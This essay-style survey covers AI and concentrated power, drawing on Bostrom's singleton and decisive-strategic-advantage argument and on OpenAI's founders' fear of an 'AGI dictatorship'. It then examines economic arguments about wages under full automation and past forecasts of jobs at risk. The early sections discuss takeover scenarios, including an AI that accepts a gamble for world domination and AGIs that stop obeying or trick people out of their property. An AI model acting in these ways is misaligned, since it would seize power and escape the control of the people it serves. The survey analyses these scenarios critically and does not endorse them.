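AI matters to this argument mainly because it could remove the obstacles that Caplan relied on. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* suggests that AI might make it easier for a totalitarian regime to overcome them. Automated surveillance could expose opponents before they organised. A ruler who could leave the administration to AI systems with fixed aims would also have less need to trust a successor. It is unknown whether such systems would keep the same aims for centuries, and the regime's survival would depend on their doing so.

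### From a technological lead to lasting dominance

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who co-edited the volume with Caplan's chapter, had earlier defined a "singleton" in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. This agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control major matters such as taxation and territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that everybody follows and enforces. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form one, partly because of the long trend from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international organisations.

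One route to a singleton begins with a technological breakthrough. The crucial stage, in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for world domination. Put together, his argument runs as follows:

1. One project makes a breakthrough in AI and improves its systems faster than rivals can copy them.
2. Its lead grows into a decisive strategic advantage.
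3. It uses that advantage to stop others from catching up, above all in technologies that matter for its own security.
4. Surveillance and other security technologies prevent challenges from within, so the arrangement may last indefinitely.

Critics have concentrated on the first two steps. *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's 2014 online discussion of the relevant chapter, included an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. One participant, Diego Caleiro, thought this requirement was too strong because a project would not need half the world economy. He suggested it could aim at a small but critical part, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, or it could steal.

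Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied that even a 10,000-fold gain would give the team only a modest fraction of world output. Ten thousand times a billion dollars is $10 trillion, about an eighth of the roughly $80 trillion the world produced in 2014. A thousandfold gain would yield $1 trillion, less than world military spending that year.

Christiano thought a dominant firm was much more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to plunder the world without serious consequences. He accepted that a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might come to hold 90% of their value if AI research suddenly became the most important resource, but he considered this unlikely. He agreed with Bostrom that very fast progress could produce a decisive advantage, especially if it took the world by surprise.

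The disagreement is largely about speed. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) summarised the sceptics' view that sudden jumps in technology are very rare, one project is unlikely to out-invent everybody else, ideas spread through trade and theft, and coalitions form against whoever is ahead. Kokotajlo argued from historical cases that a project could gain a decisive advantage even if progress was gradual. A lead measured in years is worth more when everything moves faster. If AI made research ten times as fast, a project three years ahead would hold a lead equal to thirty years of progress at the old pace, provided it could keep its discoveries secret for those three years.

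Historical examples are hard to interpret. In Grace's discussion, Joshua Fox cited Cortés and Pizarro, who each conquered an empire with a few hundred Spaniards. Others replied that disease had killed many of the Spaniards' opponents and that many local allies had joined them. Kokotajlo later added that an AI could find human allies too.

A closer parallel is the American monopoly on atomic bombs, which lasted from 1945 until the Soviet test of 1949. The United States did not use it to prevent the Soviet Union from catching up, so the third step failed. Participants disagreed about whether that step could have succeeded. The United States had few bombs at first, and the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941–42. One participant suggested that a government would decline a gamble with even odds of world dominance or destruction, whereas an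 AI without such caution might accept it. This saves the argument only where the AI itself decides, because if people control the AI, their caution, moral scruples and internal quarrels still matter.

*The Manhattan Trap* argues that if states expect superintelligence to give its first owner a decisive military advantage, that belief also makes racing to build it extremely dangerous. A state that expects to be permanently dominated has a strong reason to sabotage or attack the leader before it gains that advantage.

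### The case for a single power

Bostrom thought some singletons could be beneficial. Any singleton could solve global coordination problems, in which each party does what is best for itself and all of them end up worse off. Independent powers, for example, might never be able to stop an arms race in weapons that could cause extinction. Bostrom also listed extreme inequality among the evils a singleton could prevent. If one state, group or person seemed likely to gain superintelligence and use it against everyone else, a world authority founded beforehand might distribute the benefits more fairly.

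Joy's fear of widely available means of destruction strengthens this case. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016) considered a "doomsday device" that is cheap and easy to build once invented. Preventing its use might require extraordinary surveillance and cooperation. They suggested gradually improving international governance, but also that it might be worth favouring development paths that give some actor a decisive strategic advantage. That actor could then stabilise the world in an emergency, for example by taking central control of the dangerous technology or monitoring everyone who might use it.

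Bostrom pointed out that when a single state goes wrong, others can overtake it, intervene in it, take in its emigrants or inspire its reformers, but a bad singleton would have no neighbours to do any of this. He thought a good singleton might reduce the hazard by deliberately maintaining a variety of societies within itself. Caplan disagreed, and warned that turning to world government to handle global catastrophes could lead to something worse. If his conditional estimates measured the effect of unifying the world, a world government would have to reduce other, comparably bad risks by about 25 percentage points to offset the risk it added. Accepting that added risk could make sense to someone who thinks cheap doomsday devices are likely, but not to someone who doubts they will ever exist.

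### A minor theme in the study of AI risk

By the 2010s a small research field had formed around the dangers of AGI, and it focused mostly on machines that nobody controlled. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a 33-page survey, devotes one four-sentence paragraph to the possibility that AGI might give "overwhelming military, economic, or political power" to the groups that control it. Sotala and Yampolskiy mention a growing transfer of wealth to the owners, advanced weapons and plans for political takeovers, and grant that some of these scenarios could be catastrophic. They then turn to their main subject, AGI that causes harm even though its owners mean well.

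Labour displacement has a larger role in the survey, but as a route to loss of control. In this scenario, employers automate because it is cheaper, AGIs gradually take over most of the work and more of the decisions, and people eventually find them hard to replace even if they stop obeying. This closely resembles the first of Kaczynski's two outcomes. The second, in which the machines keep obeying a few people, received little analysis.

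One exchange in the survey applies to both. The economist Robin Hanson had compared humanity's future to retirement. Younger people could collectively take the property of retirees, who no longer produce anything, but they don't because the same laws protect their own property. AGIs might leave people their wealth for the same reason. Sotala and Yampolskiy replied that if people had negligible power, AGIs might have no reason to keep them around, and could also trick them out of their property through lawful trades. An owner of obedient machines could reason the same way about everyone else. Pensioners can also vote, and most workers expect to grow old themselves, which makes the comparison with retirement less reassuring.

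The field's preferred solution did not settle who would control the machines either. Sotala and Yampolskiy wanted AGI that respects human values, which could also restrain its owner if someone built it. A machine that only follows its owner's instructions would solve the control problem without limiting the owner's power.

### OpenAI's founders and the "AGI dictatorship"

The fear that AI would have a single owner influenced the founding of OpenAI. In 2015 Altman wrote to the entrepreneur Elon Musk that if AI was going to come anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first. Google had bought the London laboratory DeepMind the year before. OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit, and its founders said that AI should be as broadly and evenly distributed as possible.

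By 2017 OpenAI's founders had concluded that they needed far more money than donations would bring, and began negotiating over a company that could take investment. Musk wanted to run it, and wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", though he expected this to change quickly. On 20 September, Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, emailed Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Brockman. He wrote that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". Sutskever and Brockman shared Musk's worry that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, might create one. For that reason they thought it was a bad idea to set up a company in which Musk "could become a dictator if you chose to". They also asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and how AGI was connected with his political goals.

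Musk answered that he had had enough and broke off the talks. He left the board in February 2018 and later sued the company, and the email became public in November 2024 as an exhibit in the lawsuit. The email is unusually good evidence of what the founders believed, because they weren't writing for an audience. But it doesn't show that an AGI dictatorship was feasible, and everyone involved had a personal stake in who took charge.

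In April 2018 OpenAI published its charter, in which it promised to use any influence over AGI for the benefit of all and to avoid enabling uses that "harm humanity or unduly concentrate power". The charter does not define "unduly" or give anyone outside the company the right to judge. Under another clause, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting" a careful project with compatible values if that project came close to AGI first. That would end a dangerous race, as Bostrom had hoped a singleton might, but it would also concentrate power by combining two leading developers.

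OpenAI kept the promise in its charter but changed its corporate structure. In 2019 it created a company under the non-profit's control in which the first investors could earn at most 100 times their stake. In November 2023 the non-profit's board dismissed Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, most of them for Microsoft, the largest investor. Five days later Altman was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board. The board had the legal authority to dismiss him, but the company could not operate without its staff. Such a threat would carry much less weight at a laboratory where AI systems did the research.

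OpenAI removed its general ban on military uses in January 2024 and won a contract worth up to $200 million from the US Department of Defense in June 2025. The charter does not define "unduly", so it is unclear whether such work counts as unduly concentrating power. In October 2025 the company became a public benefit corporation, a business that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit, and dropped the cap on returns. The non-profit, now a foundation, kept about 26% of the shares and the right to appoint the directors, while Microsoft held about 27%.

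No laboratory has gained the sole control that Sutskever and Brockman feared. Competition explains this better than OpenAI's charter does, and some of that competition came from Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021.

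## 1983 to 2026: why wages could fall or hold under full automation

The hot-dog example worked because making buns still required people. Since the 1980s, some economists have asked what would happen to wages under full automation, meaning that the economy could produce every good and service, or a close substitute for it, without human labour. People might still work in such an economy, but economists disagree about what they would earn, mainly because they make different assumptions about what stays scarce once machine labour is plentiful.

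### Leontief's horses

Wassily Leontief, who won the 1973 Nobel prize in economics, compared workers with farm horses. He used horses and tractors as an example in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979) and based a wider argument on them in a chapter of the National Research Council's *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), which the blog Fabius Maximus (2015) reprinted.

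Leontief argued that machines took over heavy physical work in the first industrial revolution but needed people to guide them as they grew more intricate, so employers competed for workers and wages rose. Computers were now taking over the guiding too, and any worker who followed specific instructions could in principle be replaced by a machine. He saw no more reason to assume that such a worker would find another job than to assume that a horse replaced by a tractor would. Lower wages could delay the change, as feeding horses less could have delayed the switch to tractors, but only for a time, because machines keep improving and wages can fall only so far.

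He also criticised output per hour of work, the statistic on which the 1966 Commission had relied. If a telephone exchange with 1,500 operators installs automatic switchboards and handles the same number of calls, output per operator rises as the operators leave and becomes infinite when the last one goes. High productivity can therefore occur whether the need for workers is growing or disappearing. This doesn't refute the Commission, which had looked for a sudden jump in the figure and found none.

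Leontief thought the market, left to itself, would treat surplus workers as it had treated surplus horses, but he noted that people, unlike horses, can vote. If horses had been able to join the Democrats or the Republicans, he argued, Congress could have put 20 million of them out to pasture. For people, he proposed shorter working weeks, longer schooling, earlier retirement and state payments. He opposed raising hourly pay to make up for the shorter hours because higher labour costs would speed up automation. His plan assumes that people can still influence policy by voting after employers stop needing their labour, which later writers have questioned.

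The AI researcher Nils Nilsson was more optimistic. In *Artificial Intelligence, Employment, and Income* (1984), he expected AI to drastically reduce the need for toil and thought people should welcome this, since most would rather do something other than their present jobs. He gave one economic and one psychological reason why they feared it instead. The economic reason, also raised in "The Triple Revolution", was that most people get their income from a job.

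In 1982, when American unemployment passed 10%, Leontief wrote that there were reasons to believe labour would not remain the principal factor of production (quoted in Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss*, 2016). His forecast did badly over the following decades. Unemployment has generally been far lower since, and median real pay has not fallen, though it has grown little since 1979.

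The history of horses suggests some caution about that good record. According to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, people wrongly predicted the end of the working horse several times. A horse could pull about 50 times as much on a canal as on a road, but cheaper transport increased traffic so much that horses stayed in demand. Railways cut the coaches between Liverpool and Manchester from 29 a day to one in about three years. But goods and passengers still had to get to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. The internal combustion engine, however, could replace horses at nearly everything, and by 1960 the American horse population was 85% below its peak. The computers of 1983 were more like railways than the internal combustion engine, so the failure of Leontief's prediction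 is weak evidence about machines that could do everything.

### What comparative advantage guarantees

The usual reply to Leontief rests on comparative advantage, which David Ricardo worked out for trade between countries in 1817. Two parties gain from trade if each specialises in what it gives up least to produce, even if one of them is better at everything. But according to the economist Paul Krugman, Ricardo himself came to believe that machinery could lower wages even while it raised total output.

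The essay on horses applies the principle to a small farm. A horse can plough 1 acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles of goods, and a tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The tractor is better at both jobs, but it gives up 10 ton-miles of haulage for every acre it ploughs. The horse gives up only 5, so it has the comparative advantage in ploughing. If the farmer has three acres to plough and lets the horse do one, the tractor can haul an extra 10 ton-miles.

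Suppose haulage pays 10 cents per ton-mile and the horse earns the farmer a dollar a day. If its feed, stable and care cost 80 cents a day, the farmer keeps it. If more tractors bring the price of haulage down to 7 cents, the horse earns only 70 cents and the farmer sells it, even though its comparative advantage hasn't changed. The principle guarantees that the horse can do something of value, but that value can be less than the cost of its upkeep.

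In 2015 the economic historian Joel Mokyr and two co-authors wrote that comparative advantage "strongly suggests that most workers will still have useful tasks to perform". But comparative advantage is compatible with wages too low to buy enough food, as the research group Epoch AI pointed out in a 2025 essay.

What workers can buy also depends on prices. The price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930, partly because tractors reduced demand for it, and this kept some horses in work for longer. Stabling and veterinary care did not get cheaper in the same way. AI would presumably lower the price of many things people need, so workers would be able to buy less only if their pay fell faster than the cost of living.

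### Why wages might rise first and fall later

A machine that can do everything a worker does, equally well, is a perfect substitute for that worker, and its cost caps the worker's pay. If a firm can rent such a machine for $20,000 a year, including power and upkeep, it has no reason to pay a bookkeeper more than that. If the rent falls to $2,000, so does the most the bookkeeper can ask. While the machine costs more than the bookkeeper, the cap has no effect, and cheaper computers may even raise the bookkeeper's pay by making the rest of the firm more productive.

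Around 2000, Robin Hanson built this sequence into a growth model in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. Computers are expensive at first and do only the few jobs where their advantage over people is greatest, so they mostly complement human labour and wages rise. Once computers do most jobs, substitution can dominate, and wages then fall as fast as computer prices. Because firms can copy software, the model also produces a population explosion of machine minds, while the economy grows far faster than before. The fall in wages depends on machines being able to do most jobs and on firms being able to build as many as they want.

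Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, ask whether machines could eventually take over every human task. They divide all work into tasks and rank them by complexity. In their model, machines can do every task below a threshold that rises as computing power grows. If there is no limit to how complex a task people can perform, and enough of the economy's work is highly complex, people will always have work and wages may rise indefinitely. If there is a limit, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse.

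The result therefore depends on whether human ability has a ceiling. A ceiling is plausible because the brain is finite, though new and harder tasks kept appearing in the past. Korinek and Suh also found that wages could fall before machines reached that ceiling. Wages depend on how fast automation adds machine workers compared with how fast investment adds the factories, roads and equipment that make any worker productive.

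### One increase in machines, two different wages

A standard formula from growth theory shows what is at stake in that race. Let output depend on capital *K* and labour *L* like this:

output = *K*^(1/3) × *L*^(2/3)

Here *L* counts both people and machine workers who are equally able, while *K* is everything else that producers use. In a competitive market a worker earns what one more worker would add to output, which comes to

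wage = 2/3 × (*K*/*L*)^(1/3)

The economy starts with 100 people and 100 units of capital. Then 9,900 machine workers arrive, so *L* is 100 times as large. Later, capital also grows 100-fold.

| | Capital | People and machine workers | Output | Wage | Total pay of the 100 people | People's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0.67 | 67 | 67% |
| Machine workers arrive | 100 | 10,000 | 2,154 | 0.14 | 14 | 0.67% |
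| Capital catches up | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.67 | 67 | 0.67% |

With capital fixed, the wage falls to about 22% of its old level, because 100 workers now share equipment meant for one. When capital catches up, the wage recovers completely. The people's share of output is two-thirds of one per cent in both cases, because they are one worker in a hundred. Evidence that the labour share will fall almost to zero is therefore not enough to show that wages will fall.

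In the middle row, what happens to a person's income also depends on what they own. The people's total pay drops from 67 to 14, but the income from the original 100 units of capital rises from 33 to 718. If the 100 people own that capital in equal parts, each has more than seven times their previous income, even if somebody else owns all the machine workers. Anyone who owns no capital loses nearly four-fifths of their income.

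### Epoch AI's argument about scarce land

Epoch AI's essay uses a formula of this kind to argue that wages could fall below subsistence, the minimum a person needs to stay alive. In the short run, the danger is the case in the middle row. If AGI runs on computers, machine workers could multiply much faster than the rest of the capital they need. The world's computing power doubles every few years, whereas doubling the American railway network would take extensive planning and slow permitting.

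Better technology could offset the fall in wages. In the example, the wage returns to its old level without any extra capital if technology makes every combination of inputs about 4.6 times as productive. At 2% growth a year that would take 78 years, but AGI might shorten the wait by doing the research. The essay therefore considers it plausible that wages will hold or rise for many years after AGI arrives.

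The long-run argument is that wages slowly decline because some inputs, such as land, are fixed in supply. Even if machine workers and capital grow at the same rate, each has less land to work with. Before the Industrial Revolution, growing populations held wages near subsistence in this way. Wages could not stay below that level, because people starved and labour became scarcer. Machine workers remove this floor, since they need energy instead of food and can keep multiplying at wages too low for a person to survive on.

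How quickly scarce land would lower wages depends on the share of income that goes to landowners. Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), put the share for all natural resources at about 5%. If it stayed there, a 100-fold increase in both machines and capital would lower the wage by about a fifth, and halving the wage would take a millionfold increase. Modest technical progress could offset that decline for a long time. The essay's darkest scenario requires land to become a much tighter limit, for example because owners of machines outbid farmers for fields and food becomes too expensive for anyone living on wages.

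Epoch AI's essay gives a chance of about 1 in 3 that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years and 2 in 3 within 100. It supports the second figure by pointing out that technology cannot improve for ever, since growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129. That is a good reason to expect progress to stop within 30,000 years, but it is weak evidence about the next hundred. Both figures cover only wages. The essay makes clear that people could still live well on dividends, state support or charity, provided nobody takes their property away.

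### Restrepo's world, where computing power sets the wage

Pascual Restrepo, who developed the account of displacement and new tasks with Acemoglu, reached a milder conclusion about wages but an equally stark one about the labour share. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) assumes that computers can do any valuable work given enough computing power, or compute, and that the supply of compute grows without limit. For jobs that involve moving things, compute includes the energy and machinery.

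He divided work into bottleneck and supplementary work. The economy cannot keep growing without bottleneck work, such as producing energy, feeding people and advancing science. Supplementary work, such as hospitality, crafts or design, is valuable, but the economy can grow indefinitely even if nobody does any more of it. In the long run, compute takes part in all bottleneck work, and people may keep some supplementary work to themselves.

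Restrepo explains why comparative advantage would not also leave people some bottleneck jobs. If only people did some type of essential work, its supply would stay fixed while everything else multiplied, and its price would rise until it became worthwhile to use compute for it. Ricardo's theory allows for this, because a very large country that trades with a small one may produce both goods, and the large country's costs then set the prices.

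Once compute can do all the essential work, a person's contribution is the compute that the person saves. If replicating a year of your work takes 1,000 units of compute, your wage is whatever those 1,000 units would produce elsewhere. In the simplest version of the model, where all work is a bottleneck, the sum for the whole economy is

output = *A* × (compute + people's work, measured in the compute needed to replicate it)

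where *A* is what one unit of compute produces. Suppose people's work is worth 100 units. With 100 units of compute in data centres, people earn half of all income. With 9,900 units they earn 1%, at exactly the same wage. The labour share goes to zero because compute keeps growing and the number of people does not.

That point may be some way off. Restrepo cites estimates of about 10^21 operations per second for the world's computers and 10^16 to 10^18 for one human brain. By those figures, the computers equalled 1,000 to 100,000 brains, and compute would have to grow at least 80,000-fold to match everyone alive. This comparison is crude because software varies in how efficiently it uses compute.

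Restrepo also argues that workers as a group cannot lose. If some of them moved to a zone without AGI and produced things exactly as before, they would earn their old wages there, so in a competitive economy wages outside the zone must be at least as high. This argument counts only compute and human skill as scarce, which is why it doesn't rule out the 78% fall in wages in the middle row of the table. Workers who left for the zone would also need factories and land, and the AGI economy would bid up the price of both. Restrepo accepts that his argument then fails for wages alone. It still holds for wages plus the income from land and other scarce inputs, but workers who own none of these could still be worse off.

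The cap on wages need not be low or fall steadily. In a 2026 interview with Trammell and the economist Alex Imas, Patel observed that an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, cost more to rent than it had three years earlier, because smarter models made an hour of computing more valuable. Higher compute prices raise the cap, but better software lowers it by reducing the amount of compute needed to replace a person.

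The path to this end state could be smooth or rough. If compute is the limiting factor, firms automate gradually and total wages rise throughout. If compute is plentiful and algorithms are the limiting factor, each breakthrough hits one group of workers at once. Workers whom machines can't yet replace earn a premium for being scarce, and lose it as soon as their last task is automated. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, compared this premium to the pay of construction workers on data centres, which is about 32% higher than on other sites.

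### Trammell and Patel on capital, and their critics

Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI and Stanford, and Patel, who hosts a podcast, started from the French economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to grow without end because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so as capital accumulated, each unit earned less and wages rose.

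The outcome depends on whether capital's share of income rises or falls when capital grows and labour does not. If the return on each unit of capital drops so quickly that the share falls, economists call capital and labour gross complements. In an extreme case, owners as a group end up with less than before, like owners of desert wells who dig so many that water becomes almost free. If the return drops slowly enough for the share to rise, capital and labour are gross substitutes. The formula behind the table lies exactly on the border between the two, because *K* always receives a third of output. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital has not been an easy substitute for labour in the United States. They expect robots and AI to change this. A robot that needs no human operator stays useful even when there are a billion others, so capital's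 share of income would approach 100%.

This matters because people own capital much less equally than they own their labour. By Trammell and Patel's figures, the wealthiest 1% of Americans hold 54% of the publicly traded shares that households own, and the poorer half hold 1%. After their essay caused some confusion about wages, Trammell and Patel added a note in January 2026 saying that people might still work under full automation and that "absolute wages may even be very high".

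*The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* explains how that could happen. Capital may be able to produce without workers, while workers still add to output. For example, output might be *K* + √(*K* × *L*), where *K* is capital and *L* is labour. If nobody works, output is *K*. With one unit of each input, output is 2 and the worker earns 0.5, or 25% of output. With 10,000 units of capital and one worker, output is 10,100 and the worker earns 50. The wage has risen 100-fold, but labour's share of output has fallen to about 0.5%. This result depends on machines being imperfect substitutes for workers. If a machine could do exactly what the worker does, its cost would cap the wage again.

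In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) accepts that capital's share of income could rise substantially, perhaps to 70%, but doubts that labour's share would come close to zero. He argues that capital's share could reach 100% only if labour became worthless or capital grew without limit. He thinks labour would become worthless only under perfect substitution, which would leave people with no comparative advantage in anything. That overstates the effect of perfect substitution, because a person who can do the work of one machine is still worth as much as one machine. So even under perfect substitution, labour's share would fall to zero only if the number of machines kept growing.

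Albrecht's second condition therefore matters most. People save only if the return on capital exceeds the sum of their impatience, which he puts at around 3% a year, and the rate at which machines lose value. Fast progress makes AI hardware obsolete quickly, so it might lose 30% of its value a year. Capital would then have to keep returning more than 33% a year as it accumulated, or the growth would stop. This objection is strong if land, energy or anything else eventually runs short. The part about obsolescence is weaker. Last year's chip loses value because the same money now buys a better one, so savers who only replace their old chips still end up with more computing power.

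The two sides also disagree about policy. Trammell and Patel want a highly progressive tax on capital, coordinated worldwide so that owners can't avoid it by moving their machines. Albrecht replies that savers can still avoid it by saving less. There would then be fewer machines, and wages would fall as long as machines still make workers more productive. His objection applies to the transition, when labour still matters, and weakens as the economy approaches the state Trammell and Patel describe.

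In *Dos Capital*, a reply to Trammell and Patel, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that people who make economic arguments about AI often leave key assumptions unstated, sometimes without realising they have made them. Trammell and Patel gave their definition of full automation, which allows for high wages, only in the note they added after publication.

### Why wages might last

The optimistic case begins with bottlenecks, because automating most of a job can greatly raise the pay for the part people still do. Suppose a medical treatment has ten steps, and AI can do nine of them for almost nothing while a nurse must do the tenth. The number of nurses then limits the number of treatments, however many machines there are. If patients will pay $60 for a treatment and the nine automated steps cost $1, competition for nurses can push the payment for the tenth step up to $59.

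*An economic thought experiment* (2023) traces this idea to the economists William Baumol and William Bowen, who studied performers' pay in 1965. A Schubert quartet still took as many players and as many minutes as before, but musicians' pay had risen along with everyone else's. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones later applied the same reasoning to AI. They found that growth would not take off if machines automated most but not all production, because growth is limited by "what is essential and yet hard to improve". As long as one essential kind of work needs people, labour could keep a large share of income and might even increase it.

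The bottleneck argument is strong for AI that can do nearly every task, but it does not apply to AI that can do all of them. High pay for the last step that still needs workers also rewards anyone who automates that step. Trammell and Patel make this point against the hope of steering technology so that it always needs workers. Anyone who applies the bottleneck argument to the long run has to name a task that AI will remain unable to do.

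Some work might stay with people because buyers want a person to do it. Trammell's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (Forethought, 2026) states this argument as strongly as possible before arguing against it. In its example, a mild preference for human work is enough to give workers nearly all income. People get up to 10 units of satisfaction from machine-made goods and at most 1 from goods that only a person can supply, such as live concerts. As machine-made goods multiply, each additional one adds less satisfaction, while concerts stay scarce, so a growing share of spending goes to labour. With one unit of labour per person, that share is 9% when there is one unit of machine-made goods per person, 52% when there are five and 99% when there are ten.

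Imas, director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, thinks the preference could extend far beyond concerts. He told Patel that a doctor might leave every task to machines except delivering the diagnosis and supporting the patient, and still have a well-paid job if patients valued that part. In one of his experiments, people offered real money for an art print, and they offered much more for a unique print if a person had made it than if AI had. When they learned that there were 500 copies, they offered much less for the human-made print but the same for the AI-made one. Imas takes this as a sign that buyers want a connection with the artist. He says a horse was only a means of pulling something, so workers would differ from horses if their products lost value without them. But he adds that nobody has the data to tell how many jobs are like this.

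Restrepo assumes that enough compute can make up for a missing human touch, and asks whether parents would refuse a sick child the best treatment because a machine provided it. Trammell doubts that a taste for human work will sustain labour's share of income, mainly because inventors keep adding new things to buy. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have reasoned that people would soon have all the horses, cheese and yurts they wanted and would spend the rest of their money on singers. A thousand years later, singers receive almost nothing by comparison, because people buy cars and telephones. Arts, entertainment and recreation together make up 1.1% of the US economy. An evening at a concert also takes time away from more impressive machine-made entertainment. Trammell concludes that a taste for human work will slow the fall in the labour share but not reverse it, though he does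 not rule out being wrong.

Finally, some work may not be worth automating. In Restrepo's model people can keep supplementary jobs for ever, because compute has more valuable uses, such as mastering fusion energy or defending the planet against asteroids. Lichtenberg's title presents this as a prediction, but Restrepo called it an "intriguing possibility". Firms leave such a job to people only while the wage is below the cost of the compute that would replace them, so a barista could keep the job indefinitely without sharing in the growth of the economy. Even workers with a decent wage would have little leverage, because in the world Restrepo describes "we would not be missed", whereas today, he writes, the economy would collapse if half of all workers stopped working.

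## 2013 to 2024: forecasts of jobs at risk and how they turned out

From 2013 onwards, several researchers forecast what computers that already existed, or nearly did, would do to particular jobs. Enough time has passed to check most of these forecasts, whereas nobody can test a theory about full automation until machines are capable of it.

### How Frey and Osborne reached 47%

The best-known figure came from *The Future of Employment* (2013), by the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne, both at Oxford. The paper estimated that 47% of American workers were in occupations that computers could take over within "perhaps a decade or two".

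Frey and Osborne started from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes what each occupation involves. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they read the entries for 70 occupations and asked whether state-of-the-art equipment could do every task in the job, given plenty of data. They chose occupations for which they felt confident of the answer.

To extend these labels to 702 occupations, Frey and Osborne assumed that three kinds of ability would hold automation back: handling objects in cluttered surroundings, creativity, and social intelligence. Nine O*NET ratings, such as finger dexterity, originality and persuasion, stood in for these abilities. A classifier, which is a program that learns from labelled examples, then looked for the pattern that linked the nine ratings to the 70 labels. It gave each occupation a score *f* and turned the score into a probability:

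probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−*f*))

A score of 0 means a probability of 50%, 0.85 means 70% and 2 means 88%. Frey and Osborne called an occupation high-risk if its probability was above 70%, and those occupations employed 47% of workers. Another 19% worked in occupations between 30% and 70%, and 33% in occupations below 30%.

Frey and Osborne wrote that they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated", because that would also depend on wages, regulation and public acceptance. Their figure is therefore not a forecast that 47% of jobs would disappear. Many participants in the public debate ignored this.

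They tested the classifier by training it on half of the labels and having it predict the other half, repeating this a hundred times. It scored 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This is good evidence that the classifier could reproduce the experts' labels, but it has no bearing on whether those labels were right. Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, point out that the experts labelled accountants and auditors as fully automatable, although the job includes interviewing staff and interpreting how an organisation is doing. American Action Forum's *Understanding Job Loss Predictions From Artificial Intelligence* noted that the classifier could also contradict the experts, giving restaurant servers a 94% chance of automation when the experts had considered them safe.

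Coelli and Borland found that occupations needing more dexterity tended to get higher probabilities of automation, even though dexterity was supposed to protect jobs. The headline figure also depends heavily on the cut-off for high risk. By their calculation, which leaves out the self-employed, the high-risk share is 64% with a cut-off at 50%, 48% at 70%, and 31% at 90%.

### Why counting tasks gave 9%

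Frey and Osborne treated everyone in an occupation as doing the same work. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) dropped that assumption in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, using an international survey in which workers reported what they did at work. They matched the 2013 probabilities to the American respondents, estimated how the probability of automation varied with people's tasks, education and other characteristics, and then predicted a new probability for each person's job. Only 9% of American workers had a probability of 70% or more. Across 21 countries, the share also averaged 9% and ranged from 6% in Korea to 12% in Austria.

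For example, the 2013 ranking gave bookkeeping clerks a 98% chance of automation, but only 24% of them do their job without any group work or face-to-face contact. It gave retail salespeople a 92% chance, but only 4% of them work without either.

Coelli and Borland doubt that this explains most of the gap between 47% and 9%. The survey sorted workers into only 39 broad occupational groups, which hides differences between occupations. If half the workers in a group have jobs rated 95% and the other half have jobs rated 25%, a method that cannot tell them apart will rate everyone near 60%, which puts the whole group below the cut-off.

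Frey and Osborne raised a different objection in *Generative AI and the Future of Work* (2023). Engineers rarely automate a job by copying its tasks one by one. Lamplighters disappeared without anyone building a robot that could carry a ladder and climb a lamppost. An economist counting the tasks a machine could do would have called their jobs safe. This is a fair reason for caution about the 9% estimate, which also isn't independent, because Arntz and colleagues built it from the 2013 scores.

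### What happened to the jobs at risk

Coelli and Borland compared the 2013 ranking with American employment growth from 2013 to 2018. Employment grew by about 7.4% in high-risk occupations and 10.9% in the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The full set of probabilities predicted growth somewhat better, since occupations with higher probabilities grew more slowly. But economists already knew that routine office and sales jobs were doing badly. Employment in these jobs grew by about 1%, compared with 11% or 12% in other broad groups. Once Coelli and Borland accounted for this, any predictive power the 2013 probabilities added was indistinguishable from chance.

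The ranking did little better over a longer period. In *Oops, the Predicted 47 Percent of Job Loss From AI Didn't Happen* (2022), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, found a correlation of only 0.26 between risk scores and job losses from 2013 to 2021, so the scores accounted for about 7% of the variation. Employment of insurance underwriters, ranked among the most at risk, grew by 16.4%, while employment of recreational therapists, ranked the safest, fell by 8.9%.

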